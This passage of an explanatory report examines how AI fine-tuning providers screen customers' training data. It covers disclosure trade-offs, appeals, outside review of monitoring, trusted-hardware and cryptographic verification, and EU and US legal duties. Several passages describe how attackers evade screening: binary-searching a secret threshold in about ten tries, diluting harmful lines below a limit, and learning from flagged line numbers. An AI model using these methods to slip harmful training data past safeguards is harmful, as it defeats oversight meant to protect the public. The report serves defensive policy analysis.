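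In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer had set the moderation tool to flag anything scoring above 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it still flagged nothing. OpenAI had accepted the same file for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, but not for fine-tuning the newer models. A second participant complained about spending time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later.

In a third case, which concerns the model check, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into a plan for analysing it. According to the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, when the model failed, the customer retrained on an older dataset that had previously produced a passing model, using the same settings and random seed. That model now failed too. The cause was apparently at OpenAI, rather than the run-to-run variation in test scores that Fraser and colleagues found. A reply in the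 thread said the company had rolled out an update to prevent the problem and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying. Until then, a customer who trusted the failure message might have spent days cleaning data that had nothing wrong with it.

A complete list of the flagged lines wouldn't have solved the problem for the Azure customer whose classifier needed violent examples, because the organisation couldn't remove those lines without spoiling the classifier. The error message that Ayala posted gives a count of 70 for violence and has a heading for the line numbers, but lists none.

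The first two customers needed to know which lines had caused the rejection. The third needed a dated notice that the check had changed, from which an attacker would have learned almost nothing. Ayala's organisation needed someone with the authority to make an exception.

The helpline is in a similar position to Ayala's organisation. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, so the helpline might go to Microsoft instead. It would learn nothing new from a notice that its file had failed screening for self-harm. The severity threshold would be more useful, because the helpline could run its messages through a similar filter and estimate how many would exceed the limit. But the messages over the limit would include those the helpline most needs its classifier to recognise.

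Clearer rules would save the helpline time. If a counsellor takes a minute to label each message, 4,000 messages take about 67 hours. Before that work began, the managers would want to know that they needed an exception and whom to ask for it.

Disclosure could also expose bias that no single customer can see, because each customer knows only about its own files. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 harmless jobs, 200 of them from health organisations, and wrongly flags 20 of those 200 and 80 of the rest. The overall false positive rate is only 1%, but a job from a health organisation is about 12 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a job from any other customer.

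Published rules may not show how a provider treats its largest customers either. Klyman points out that companies in restricted industries may negotiate more permissive contracts, while regulators and the public assume the published policy applies to everyone. A small organisation that reads the rules and decides not to apply may never learn that others got exceptions.

### What secrecy protects

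The case for secrecy is that a rule precise enough for honest customers to follow would also help attackers evade screening. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more generally that the company can't publish all the information relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic omitted some monitoring weaknesses from its public August risk report to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. Neither example is about fine-tuning, but a provider could give similar reasons for withholding its screening rules.

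The argument for keeping screening rules secret is strongest for thresholds. If a provider rejects any file in which more than 1% of the lines are harmful, an attacker who knows this can put ten harmful lines in a file of 1,000 without exceeding the limit. One of the attacks that Egler and colleagues recreated used exactly that mixture.

Secrecy alone doesn't protect a threshold for long, however. An attacker can submit a file with 500 harmful lines out of 1,000, then 250 if it fails or 750 if it passes, and continue halving the range. Because

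$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

about ten attempts are enough to find the limit. Microsoft doesn't charge for a file that fails its data check, so the failed attempts would cost nothing. To keep the threshold secret, a provider would also have to limit resubmissions or look for a series of nearly identical files. Unfortunately, an honest customer who has received no useful explanation might do much the same thing, splitting the file in half again and again to find the offending lines.

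The hardest choice is whether to tell customers which lines were flagged. Most honest customers need the line numbers, but an attacker could delete those lines, keep the harmful ones that the filter missed, and learn a little more about the filter from each rejection. Naming only the category of the flagged content reveals much less, but it leaves a customer with thousands of lines to search.

Keeping the training check separate from the public moderation tool involves a similar trade-off. If the two were identical, customers could test their files before uploading them, but so could attackers. The public tool also flagged nothing in most of the attack files that Egler and colleagues tried, so OpenAI has good reason to run another check as well. It could still warn customers that a file may pass the public tool and fail the training check.

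Publishing the categories helps attackers less. They can see what Microsoft's four categories leave out, such as advice on shoplifting, but a provider can add a category or state that the list is incomplete. Hiding the list would leave the gap in place and make customers and researchers less likely to point it out. Outside scrutiny might be useful, since companies don't always notice their own gaps. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed.

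An attacker probably wouldn't benefit from learning only that a provider screens data, and knowing this might deter some attackers. Thinking Machines' terms may also deter them, but they leave honest customers as well as attackers unsure about the screening.

Attackers can learn only their odds from an overall detection rate. If a check catches 56% of harmful jobs, an attacker has a 44% chance of getting past it in one attempt and a 69% chance of getting past it at least once in two independent attempts. A breakdown by attack method would be much more useful to them, because it would show which method to choose. A provider could reasonably publish the overall figure and keep the breakdown private.

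Keeping the rules secret is also less useful against the most capable attackers. They can write files in which no individual line looks harmful, so they gain little from knowing the limit on harmful lines.

### Private explanations and appeals

A provider could give some customers more detailed explanations than others. Verified customers could receive the line numbers of rejected examples, while anonymous accounts receive only the category of violation. The provider could also limit how many detailed explanations each customer receives per month. An attacker who passed verification would still benefit from the detail, but would have fewer chances to learn from rejections and more to lose.

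A provider can explain a rejection in detail without storing more data. The customer already has the file, so the provider only needs to list the line numbers and categories of the flagged examples. It has to send this list with the rejection, because if it keeps only the verdict, as Microsoft does, it can't reconstruct the reasons if the customer complains later.

Some customers need a way to appeal, because their data is correct and the filter's judgement is wrong for their purpose. At the moment, they sometimes use the public forum for this. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer posted two job numbers and asked someone from OpenAI to look at them. The customer whose old dataset had stopped passing did get an answer. Appealing in public works poorly for a clinic or a helpline, which can't easily discuss its data there.

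A private appeal can also intrude on privacy, because somebody may have to read the disputed material. The helpline could reduce the need for this by explaining its purpose and supplying 20 invented messages with realistic labels. If that wasn't enough, the reviewer could ask to see a few of the flagged lines without copying them.

An exception won on appeal should also last. If the helpline wins one for self-harm content but has to appeal again whenever it adds new messages or the provider updates its filter, it still can't plan. The provider could attach the exception to the project and continue to test each finished model.

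Reviewing appeals might not take much staff time. At the assumed rates, 10,000 jobs produce 106 flags. If customers appealed every flag and each appeal took half an hour to review, the work would take 53 hours. With a false positive rate of 5%, it would take about 250 hours. A large provider could probably handle either workload, although dishonest customers would also appeal, and some would have convincing stories.

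### Measuring and publishing error rates

Appeals would also help the provider measure its false positive rate. Because nearly all jobs are harmless, it can get a good estimate without opening any file that passed. If it flags 106 of 10,000 jobs and reviewers clear 100 of them, the false positive rate is about 1%. The provider would also have to review a sample of the flagged jobs whose owners didn't appeal, since some honest customers will give up or go elsewhere.

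Estimating the detection rate requires a different method, because a provider doesn't know how many harmful jobs it has missed. It could recreate known attacks, as Egler and colleagues did, and submit them to its own service. The estimate would probably be too high, since real attackers may use unpublished methods. A provider that reports this estimate should therefore also say how many attacks it tried and when.

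### Confidential review by outsiders

Customers would have more reason to believe these figures if an outside reviewer produced them. The reviewer could see the thresholds, test the checks and publish the results without publishing the rules. Anthropic has begun to use outside review for its wider safety work. In October 2026 it announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

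In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an earlier METR review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They worked from the internal version of the August report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence had suggested. The review did not concern customers' training data, but a provider's account of its screening could mislead in the same way if it described the procedure accurately but left out the cases in which the procedure failed.

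Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while it reviewed the text. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't know whether a company with a veto would have allowed a harsher one. The terms had improved by November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A review of fine-tuning checks would need at least these later terms, because the checks are partly secret by design.

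Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants reviewers to publish as much of their evidence as possible. If they publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company can more easily get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. Screening should be easier to assess, because a reviewer who writes the test files knows which ones are meant to be harmful. The reviewer could publish the number and type of files and the overall results, but withhold the thresholds and the attacks that succeeded.

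Such a test needn't involve any customer's data, and it wouldn't be very expensive. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%, a reviewer would need to submit about 300 varied, harmless jobs and get no false alarms. Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 to train a model, so training 300 would cost about $36,000. Testing only the data check would cost much less, because the check happens before training. The main difficulty would be making the files realistic, since a test that used only recipes and office emails wouldn't show how the provider treats a crisis helpline.

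### When disclosure changes what providers do

Publishing more information doesn't guarantee better screening. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine rules that require AI developers to describe their own training data. They don't discuss customers' data, but their three reasons why disclosure fails could also apply to disclosing screening rules.

One problem with disclosure is that the information may not be what people need. The helpline's callers want to know whether anyone will read their messages, while the helpline wants to know why its file failed and how to appeal. A regulator might care most about error rates. A list of 13 categories doesn't adequately cover any of this.

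Providers may also disclose information that nobody checks for accuracy. Shen and colleagues use American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of randomly sampled products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content, yet from 1998 to 2008 it secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Claims about screening should be easier to check than claims about a developer's training data, because an outsider can submit test files and see what happens. But a researcher who submits harmful files may be breaking the provider's rules. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its usage policy. A provider that wanted outsiders to verify its claims would have to permit such tests explicitly.

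Even accurate information may have no effect. According to Shen and colleagues, it works only if people understand it, have a real alternative, and make choices that put pressure on the company to improve. Businesses that buy fine-tuning can probably understand an error rate, but they have fewer alternatives now that OpenAI is leaving the market, and some of the remaining services disclose less than Microsoft does.

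Competition could also lead providers to screen badly. A service that checks nothing has a false positive rate of zero, so customers who compared only that figure would choose it. If they compared only detection rates, a provider could look better by flagging more jobs, including harmless ones. Shen and colleagues describe a similar effect in food labelling, where a rule on sesame allergens led more companies to list sesame as an ingredient because they were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting it. Providers would therefore have to publish both rates, measured on the same set of jobs.

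Voluntary disclosure has recently been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on a 100-point scale, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The 2025 edition changed many of the questions and added new companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. The index also covers companies' main models, not their fine-tuning checks, and it doesn't score Microsoft or Thinking Machines. Still, it found that companies tend to publish the results of their risk evaluations but say too little about the methods for outsiders to reproduce them.

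The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more transparent than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Large banks have already influenced how Anthropic designs its monitoring, and they could also ask a fine-tuning provider for its error rates. The helpline lacks their bargaining power, so it would benefit only if the provider published the figures instead of giving them to the banks in confidence.

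## Ways to screen data without exposing it

Even if a provider published all its screening rules, its systems would still have to read the helpline's messages, and callers would have to trust the provider about who else saw them. Several techniques are meant to replace some of that trust. With an ordinary automated check, the customer relies on the provider, while with protected hardware, the customer relies mostly on the company that made the chip. A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics, but it takes more computation and, in hosted fine-tuning, protects less than its name suggests.

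### Automated checks without human access

The simplest option is to have software screen the file without any person reading it, as Microsoft does in its private workspaces. The provider holds the file and runs the filter, and only the verdict and any categories the file failed leave the workspace.

Having software screen the data, with no person reading it, adds almost no cost. For a helpline, it also removes what callers would probably mind most, a stranger reading their words. But the helpline can't confirm that the screening works as promised. The provider's engineers control the machines, so they could change the software to save flagged lines, and the helpline would still receive the same verdict. It also means that no one can review a flag to clear a false alarm.

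### Checks inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor with encrypted memory, so the machine's operator can't look inside. When a program starts there, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that never leaves the hardware. Customers can verify the signature before they send their data, and if they recognise the fingerprint, they know which program will read it.

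*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test a model when its owner and the auditor don't trust each other. The environment creates a new pair of keys and proves that it did so. The owner then sends the encrypted model weights, the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and scoring code, and only the environment can decrypt them. It runs the test and releases a single overall score, with a signed record of the model and the test that produced it.

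The same steps should work for a training file, though the team didn't try this. The helpline would encrypt its 4,000 messages so that only the approved filter could open them. The provider would receive the filter's result but couldn't read the file. Training would also have to happen in the protected area, because it needs the readable text.

In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) showed that this is practical for models of moderate size. Their system prepares a dataset, computes statistics on it and fine-tunes a model, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor that both support protected execution. It produces signed evidence of each step without revealing the dataset to whoever checks the evidence. The team fine-tuned three models with about four to eight billion parameters. On the same protected hardware, producing the evidence added less than 11%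 to the time for common operations. They didn't test a safety filter, but the number of lines a filter flags is also a statistic about a dataset.

The cost rises when a dataset stays on an ordinary disk, where the operator could swap records between the check and the training. To prevent this, the system fingerprints each record as the program reads it and multiplies the results:

$$H = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i)$$

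Here *d* is a record, *i* its position in the dataset and *h* the function that turns the two into a number. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the software can shuffle the data for training without changing *H*, but changing a record or its position in the dataset would change it. With this protection, computing statistics on a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332. When the same data fitted in protected memory, as the helpline's file easily would, the evidence added about four seconds to a job of more than five hours.

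Much of this efficiency comes from protected graphics processors. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics processor. The protection only about doubled the cost, and the rest of the difference came from the slower hardware.

The hardware is the weak point. Chantasantitam and colleagues do not analyse physical tampering or attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing. A provider that owns the data centre has physical access to the machines, so the hardware probably protects the helpline better against a curious employee than against a determined provider. AWS supplied the protected hardware for the *Attestable Audits* prototype, so a customer of AWS's own fine-tuning service would be relying on the company it wanted to keep out. Schnabl and colleagues note that repeating an audit on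 several vendors' hardware makes the result more trustworthy but the data less safe, because a breach of any one environment can leak everything.

Customers also need to know what the approved program does. If the provider keeps its filter secret, the helpline can confirm that the usual filter ran, but can't rule out that the filter hides message text in its output. An outside reviewer could inspect the program and publish its fingerprint, and the environment could limit the output to "pass" or "fail". The trained weights are harder to contain, because they may include memorised messages. If the provider runs the model on ordinary machines, it can also read every new message.

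When the filter flags something, someone may need to investigate. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, designed a system that lets engineers diagnose fine-tuning problems without seeing the data. The engineers send commands from a separate area, and the software labels each piece of data by its sensitivity. Anything computed from several pieces gets the most sensitive of their labels. Only results with the lowest label can leave, and only approved functions can lower a label, for example by masking names or adding noise to a statistic. The system slowed fine-tuning by less than 5% compared with an ordinary trusted execution environment.

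A reviewer could use a system like this to read flagged messages with the names and places masked. This would help, but other details in a crisis message can still identify its sender. For example, masking software might leave in a sentence about a brother who teaches at the school where the fire was.

### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Suppose the helpline wants to show that fewer than 40 of its 4,000 messages exceed a severity limit. It first commits to a scrambled fingerprint of the file, so that it can't substitute a different file later. Software then turns the filter's calculation into a list of equations, and the helpline's computer finds the values that satisfy them. The checker tests the equations at random points, in a form that hides the values. If the helpline had cheated on even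 one step, the test would almost certainly fail.

Checking a proof is usually fast, even when producing it is slow, because the checker doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation. Buyers should read claims of "zero-knowledge" carefully. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that people in the cryptocurrency field often use the term for proofs that are short but don't necessarily hide the data.

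A more basic difficulty with hosted fine-tuning is that the provider needs the text to train the model. The helpline could prove to a provider that its file was clean without revealing its contents, but it would then have to hand the file over anyway. Proofs are more useful to a customer that trains on its own machines and has to satisfy an outsider, or to a provider that has to satisfy a regulator without disclosing customers' files.

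Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, set out to prove a whole training run. Before training, the trainer commits to the original model, the settings and a dataset in which each example carries labels for its source, licence and category. For every training step, the trainer proves that the examples came from that dataset and that the weights changed as the settings require, apart from small rounding errors. The software then merges these proofs into one. It also enforces a data policy in the form of quotas:

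$$\sum_t M e_t \le \gamma$$

In this formula, *e* marks the examples used in step *t*, *M* sorts them into categories, and γ lists the maximum number of examples from each category allowed in one pass through the data. The team set quotas of 600 medical and 900 financial examples per pass. The checker learns that the totals stayed within the limits, but not which examples the trainer used. If a run breaks a quota, the software stops merging the proofs, so the checker has no final proof and nothing to investigate.

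Using instruction-following examples in English and Chinese, the team trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged. Producing a proof took 16.8 seconds per training step for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. With 64 examples per step, one pass through the helpline's file would take 63 steps, or about 18 minutes of proving for the small adapter. Checking the final proof took about 0.18 seconds. The proof-friendly arithmetic made the models 2% to 3% worse on a standard measure of text prediction.

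Those figures are hard to apply to a commercial service because they depend on the size of the original model, which Akgül and colleagues don't appear to name. The policy they tested is also much simpler than a safety check. It counts labels that someone attached beforehand, so a harmful example labelled "general" would count towards the general quota and pass. They suggest counting toxic examples as an extension, but report no test of it.

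*ZKPROV* (2025) addresses the labelling problem with an authority that approves datasets. The model's owner then proves that it trained the model on an approved dataset, without revealing the contents. In the helpline's case, an ethics board could read the messages once, and everyone else could rely on its approval. The messages would still be exposed, but only to one trusted body.

Proving how the finished model performs takes less computation than proving how it was trained. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call proving a full training run "prohibitively expensive" for current language models in *zkLLMPoT*. In their method, the auditor chooses a measure and an acceptable range of scores, and the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test text only after that, so the trainer can't prepare the model for it. The trainer then proves the score without revealing the weights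 or the training data. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the main operations, which the team measured separately, so a complete proof could take longer.

The auditor could use this as a model check, for instance by measuring how likely the model is to produce a set of refusals. But without the training file to draw questions from, the auditor would probably miss a hidden trigger.

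### Checking that the provider trained as agreed

Customers also have reason to check on the provider. A provider could save money by skipping some of the training or using a cheaper model, and a dishonest one could add a backdoor. Customers of a closed model never see the weights, so they can't easily detect any of this.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AFTUNE, a system that lets customers spot-check a provider's training run. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. During training, which runs on ordinary hardware, the provider saves the values that enter and leave each block and sends the customer a hash, or fingerprint, of them. Afterwards, the customer picks some blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment recomputes them and reports whether the results match the saved values,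 without the weights ever leaving the provider.

The provider has to commit to all the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will pick. If it tampered with *k* blocks and the customer checks a fraction π of the total, the chance of catching it is approximately

$$P \approx 1-(1-\pi)^k$$

Tampering with many blocks is therefore easy to catch. The table gives the chances that Jin and colleagues calculated for Llama-3.1-8B trained on 2,048 examples.

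| What the provider did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5% at random | 99.3% |
| Skipped a quarter of the steps | 5% at random | 87.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the data | 20% at random | 35.9% |
| Replaced 10% of the data | 10% of the blocks that receive the data | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights in one step | 50% at random | 50.0% |

A customer who worries only that the provider will skip work needs to check very little, but one who fears a backdoor has to check much more or guess where the provider would put it.

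AFTUNE lengthened training by 11% to 28% for Qwen3-14B and by 18% to 36% for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on block size. By comparison, Jin and colleagues cite cryptographic systems that require thousands of times as much computation as simply running the model and add up to 15 minutes per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. A training step takes more computation than generating a token, so *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* probably achieved its 17 seconds per step with a much smaller model, a faster method or both.

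Storage is a bigger obstacle. With the Llama model, the saved values for 2,048 examples took up 131 to 201 gigabytes. At that rate, one pass through the helpline's 4,000 messages would produce roughly 260 to 390 gigabytes. The values saved near the model's input correspond closely to the text, so someone who obtained them could probably reconstruct many of the messages. To let the helpline check the provider's work, the provider would have to keep a second, much larger copy of the data until the audit was over.

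### Planting test data

AFTUNE can show that the provider trained the helpline's model properly, but not that the provider kept its promise to leave the helpline's data out of its other models. To test that, a customer can plant a canary, which is an invented item that a model could have learned only from the customer's data. The helpline could add 40 made-up messages with unique phrases to its file, then test whether the provider's general model assigns those phrases unusually high probability.

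This works best when a model learns to reproduce text. It works poorly for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to ratings of its answers and leaves little exact wording behind. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, designed a test for that case. They consider a provider that promises not to train on documents its users upload. An auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker, asks the model to insert an odd string of letters whenever it sees the marker, and gives slightly better ratings to answers that do so. If the provider trains on the documents along with the ratings, the model should learn a faint link between the two. The auditor later measures

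$$s = \text{average of}\ \big[\log p(m \mid d_{\text{marked}}) - \log p(m \mid d)\big]$$

where *m* is the odd string and *d* a new document with or without the marker. A score clearly above zero suggests that the provider broke its promise.

For each of two datasets, the team trained 50 models in line with the promise and 50 in violation of it, with canaries making up 1% of the training data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the compliant models, the test detected 67% of the violating models on a question-answering dataset and 60% on meeting summaries. These estimates are rough because each is based on only 50 violating models, and the interval around the 67% runs from 33% to 77%. With ordinary canaries made of random text, the test detected 10%, no better than chance.

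Falsely accusing 10% of honest providers is a high error rate for a charge this serious. If one provider in 20 broke its promise, only about 26% of the accusations would be correct. The signal also almost disappeared when canaries made up 0.1% of the data, and a small customer's share of a large provider's data could be far lower. The models tested had at most about two billion parameters. The auditor also needs the probabilities behind a model's answers, which not every provider offers. To choose the threshold, the auditor would need models from providers known to have kept their promise, which it would lack in practice. It could, however, compare the result with strings it never planted.

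The test therefore suits a regulator or a group of customers better than a single helpline, and a negative result wouldn't clear the provider. It also detects only whether a model was trained on the data, so it would miss an employee who read the messages or sold a copy.

### Weak filters and disputed flags

Proving that a filter ran doesn't make it better at catching harmful data. Even a flawless proof that OpenAI's moderation classifier had run would have certified most of Egler and colleagues' attack files as clean.

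Protected hardware is more promising because it can run a sophisticated check at close to normal speed. The auditing agent that Egler and her co-authors tested could in principle work inside a trusted execution environment, though the agent's own model would have to run there too. Its reports, which copy suspicious lines in full, would stay inside, and only the risk score would leave. A cryptographic proof of the same work would have to cover every token the agent wrote, which would currently take far too long.

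False alarms remain a problem even with a good check. At the rates assumed earlier, about 100 of every 106 flagged jobs are harmless. If nobody can look at the data, the provider has to reject all 106 or accept the six harmful ones with the rest. The environment could send the flagged line numbers to the customer alone, which would expose the data to nobody new. An honest customer could then correct or explain those lines, but the provider would have to take the explanation on trust. To settle a dispute, someone outside the customer's organisation usually has to see at least a few lines.

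### What providers have deployed

Microsoft already checks training files automatically, without human access. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced similar designs for monitoring models in use. Judging by their fine-tuning guides, OpenAI and Microsoft don't appear to offer cryptographic proofs or checks run in protected hardware, although a provider could use such hardware without advertising it. The systems described in the papers here are research prototypes. A customer can, however, plant canaries without the provider's help.

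Chantasantitam and colleagues report that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure already support protected graphics processors and that AI companies are exploring protected machines. The helpline could rent a protected machine and fine-tune an open-weight model on it, and the cloud company shouldn't be able to read the messages. But unless the cloud company required an approved filter to run on the same machine, nobody would screen the file, and a customer with a harmful dataset would get the same privacy.

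## What the law requires and permits

Training files like the helpline's contain personal data, so privacy law limits how a provider may inspect them. As of late 2026, neither EU law nor US federal law imposes a general duty to search customers' training files for harmful content. But under US law, a provider that finds evidence of certain crimes against children must report it.

### The provider's role under EU privacy law

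Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data for the controller, following its instructions. The helpline is a controller because it collected the messages and chose to train a classifier on them. A provider that only trains the classifier is a processor.

A company can have different roles in different activities. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), a processor may choose suitable technical methods for carrying out its instructions. But if it starts processing data for its own purposes, the Board considers it a controller for that processing, and it may face sanctions for exceeding its instructions. The provider's role therefore depends on why it inspects the customer's file.

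| Reason for inspecting | Provider's role | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| The helpline asks for a safety test | Processor | An instruction from the helpline |
| The provider enforces its own usage policy | Disputed | If it is a controller, its own legal basis |
| The provider keeps flagged messages to improve its filter | Controller | Its own legal basis and a compatible purpose |

A provider that screens data to enforce its policies can argue that screening is part of the service the customer ordered. The helpline accepted the terms, wants a safe model and left the choice of filter to the provider. But Microsoft's customers can't change the thresholds for training data, and an instruction the customer can't change looks more like the provider's own decision. The argument for calling the provider a processor seems strongest for an automated check that keeps only a verdict, and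 weakest for human review that may end with the provider suspending the customer.

Whether the provider is a controller or a processor matters most for sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data and other special categories of personal data unless one of ten exceptions applies. A company's legitimate interests, the usual basis for fighting fraud and abuse, are not an exception. Many of the helpline's messages reveal something about the sender's mental health. A provider that screened them as a controller might need explicit consent from people it can't identify, or a law allowing the screening for reasons of substantial public interest. As a processor, it could rely on the helpline's exception.

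A strict view of the roles could therefore leave a provider without a clear legal basis for enforcing its safety rules on the most sensitive files. No published ruling seems to address this for fine-tuning.

### What the helpline may do with its messages

Purpose limitation means an organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not use it for an incompatible one. The senders wrote to get help from a counsellor. A classifier that brings urgent messages to a counsellor sooner serves a closely related purpose, which supports the helpline's case, but the sensitivity of the messages weakens that case. Improving a provider's filter for thousands of unrelated customers is much further from the senders' purpose.

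The helpline also needs its own Article 9 exception. Explicit consent is impractical because a person in crisis shouldn't have to read a consent form before getting help, and many past senders can't be traced. The exception for health or social care might apply if national law allows it and everyone who handles the data has a duty of secrecy. Because national laws differ, the same project could be lawful in some EU countries but not others.

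Data minimisation limits an organisation to the data it needs. If 2,000 messages produced an equally accurate classifier, the helpline would struggle to justify uploading 4,000. The principle also affects how a provider designs its checks. A provider can easily defend a check that keeps only a verdict, but it would need a stronger reason to use a tool like the one Egler and colleagues tested, which copies suspicious lines in full.

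Deleting the file may not end these duties. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. If the helpline's classifier has memorised a message, the sender's request for erasure might extend to the model and its checkpoints.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make it easier to rely on legitimate interests when developing and operating AI. In July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the amendments still had to go through the legislative process.

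### Roles in provider contracts

In its agreement, Thinking Machines Lab makes the customer the controller of personal data and itself the processor, and promises to process the data only on the customer's documented instructions. The same agreement lets the company monitor customers' content for "trust and safety purposes", which are at least partly the company's own. Customers must guarantee that they have a lawful basis for sharing the data and have given any required notices.

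The company's promise not to use customers' content to improve its technology may also have a gap. A separate data-processing agreement, which takes precedence on data-protection matters, lets the company anonymise personal data and use the result for its own purposes. Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but crisis messages are hard to anonymise.

The helpline probably couldn't use Tinker on these terms anyway, because they prohibit uploading health information, financial information and other sensitive data. A large customer can negotiate an enterprise agreement that overrides the standard terms, but a small charity may not be able to.

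Anthropic's terms for Covered Models allow it to retain and review prompts and outputs. For customers on cloud platforms, the terms state that Anthropic processes this data "on Customer's behalf", as a processor does. But Anthropic decided that the review was necessary, and under the GDPR a company's role depends more on the facts than on the label in a contract. A regulator could therefore consider Anthropic a controller for the review.

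Microsoft says it processes data in its hosted models to provide the service and to monitor for breaches of its terms. Its Data Protection Addendum covers both purposes. Microsoft also promises not to use customer data to improve its own or other companies' products without explicit permission. Even if the helpline gave permission, it would still need a lawful basis for sharing the senders' messages for that purpose.

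A processor's promise to follow instructions also has an exception for legal duties. The GDPR limits this exception to EU and member state law, but Thinking Machines' contract extends it to any law that applies to the company. An American provider with such a contract could obey a US court order like the 2025 one requiring OpenAI to preserve logs without breaching the contract, but still have to justify itself to a European regulator.

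### Reporting child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it. They report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes information to the police. The section doesn't require them to monitor customers or to search, screen or scan for the material. It covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, so it appears to cover hosted fine-tuning.

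Congress had a constitutional reason not to require searches. If the government orders a company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The limits on warrantless searches would then apply, and the court could exclude the evidence.

A provider that makes a report must preserve the reported content for a year, so it can't keep a promise to delete everything except the verdict. A provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

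The duty can also apply to a text-only file, because the REPORT Act of 2024 extended it to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) credits the law with raising platforms' trafficking reports from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. If a 13-year-old wrote to the helpline that an adult she met online wanted her to travel to him, a provider's employee who read her message in the training file might have to report it. If software flagged the message and nobody read it, the provider would probably not have actual knowledge, though it isn't settled how much a company can "know" through its software.

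A provider can therefore avoid some reporting duties by not screening data, but a bill before Congress could weaken that incentive. According to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), the bill would let victims sue online services that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly host abuse material. Recklessness usually means disregarding a substantial risk, so ignorance would be a weaker defence. A proposed amendment to the Senate's defence bill included the measure, but the House version did not, and the final text had not been published as of December 5.

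AI companies already report child sex abuse material found in training data, but the public figures don't show how much comes from customers' files. NCMEC received 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services in 2025. According to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg), Amazon found the material in data it had gathered to improve its own models. Amazon said about 99.97% of the reports came from "non-proprietary training data", which leaves about 330 from other sources that it didn't describe.

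NCMEC counted more than 12,000 reports involving abuse material in AI training data, excluding Amazon's. It did not separate developers' own datasets from customers' uploads. OpenAI and Google told Bloomberg that they had found possible abuse material while scanning training data and had reported it. Anthropic said it had not reported any from its own training data.

Amazon's scanner compared files with a database of known images, using deliberately broad criteria that produced many false positives. NCMEC couldn't act on the reports because Amazon had no details of where the material came from. A provider that scanned a customer's file would at least know who had uploaded it. A correct report would therefore be much more useful, but a false one could lead the police to investigate an innocent customer.

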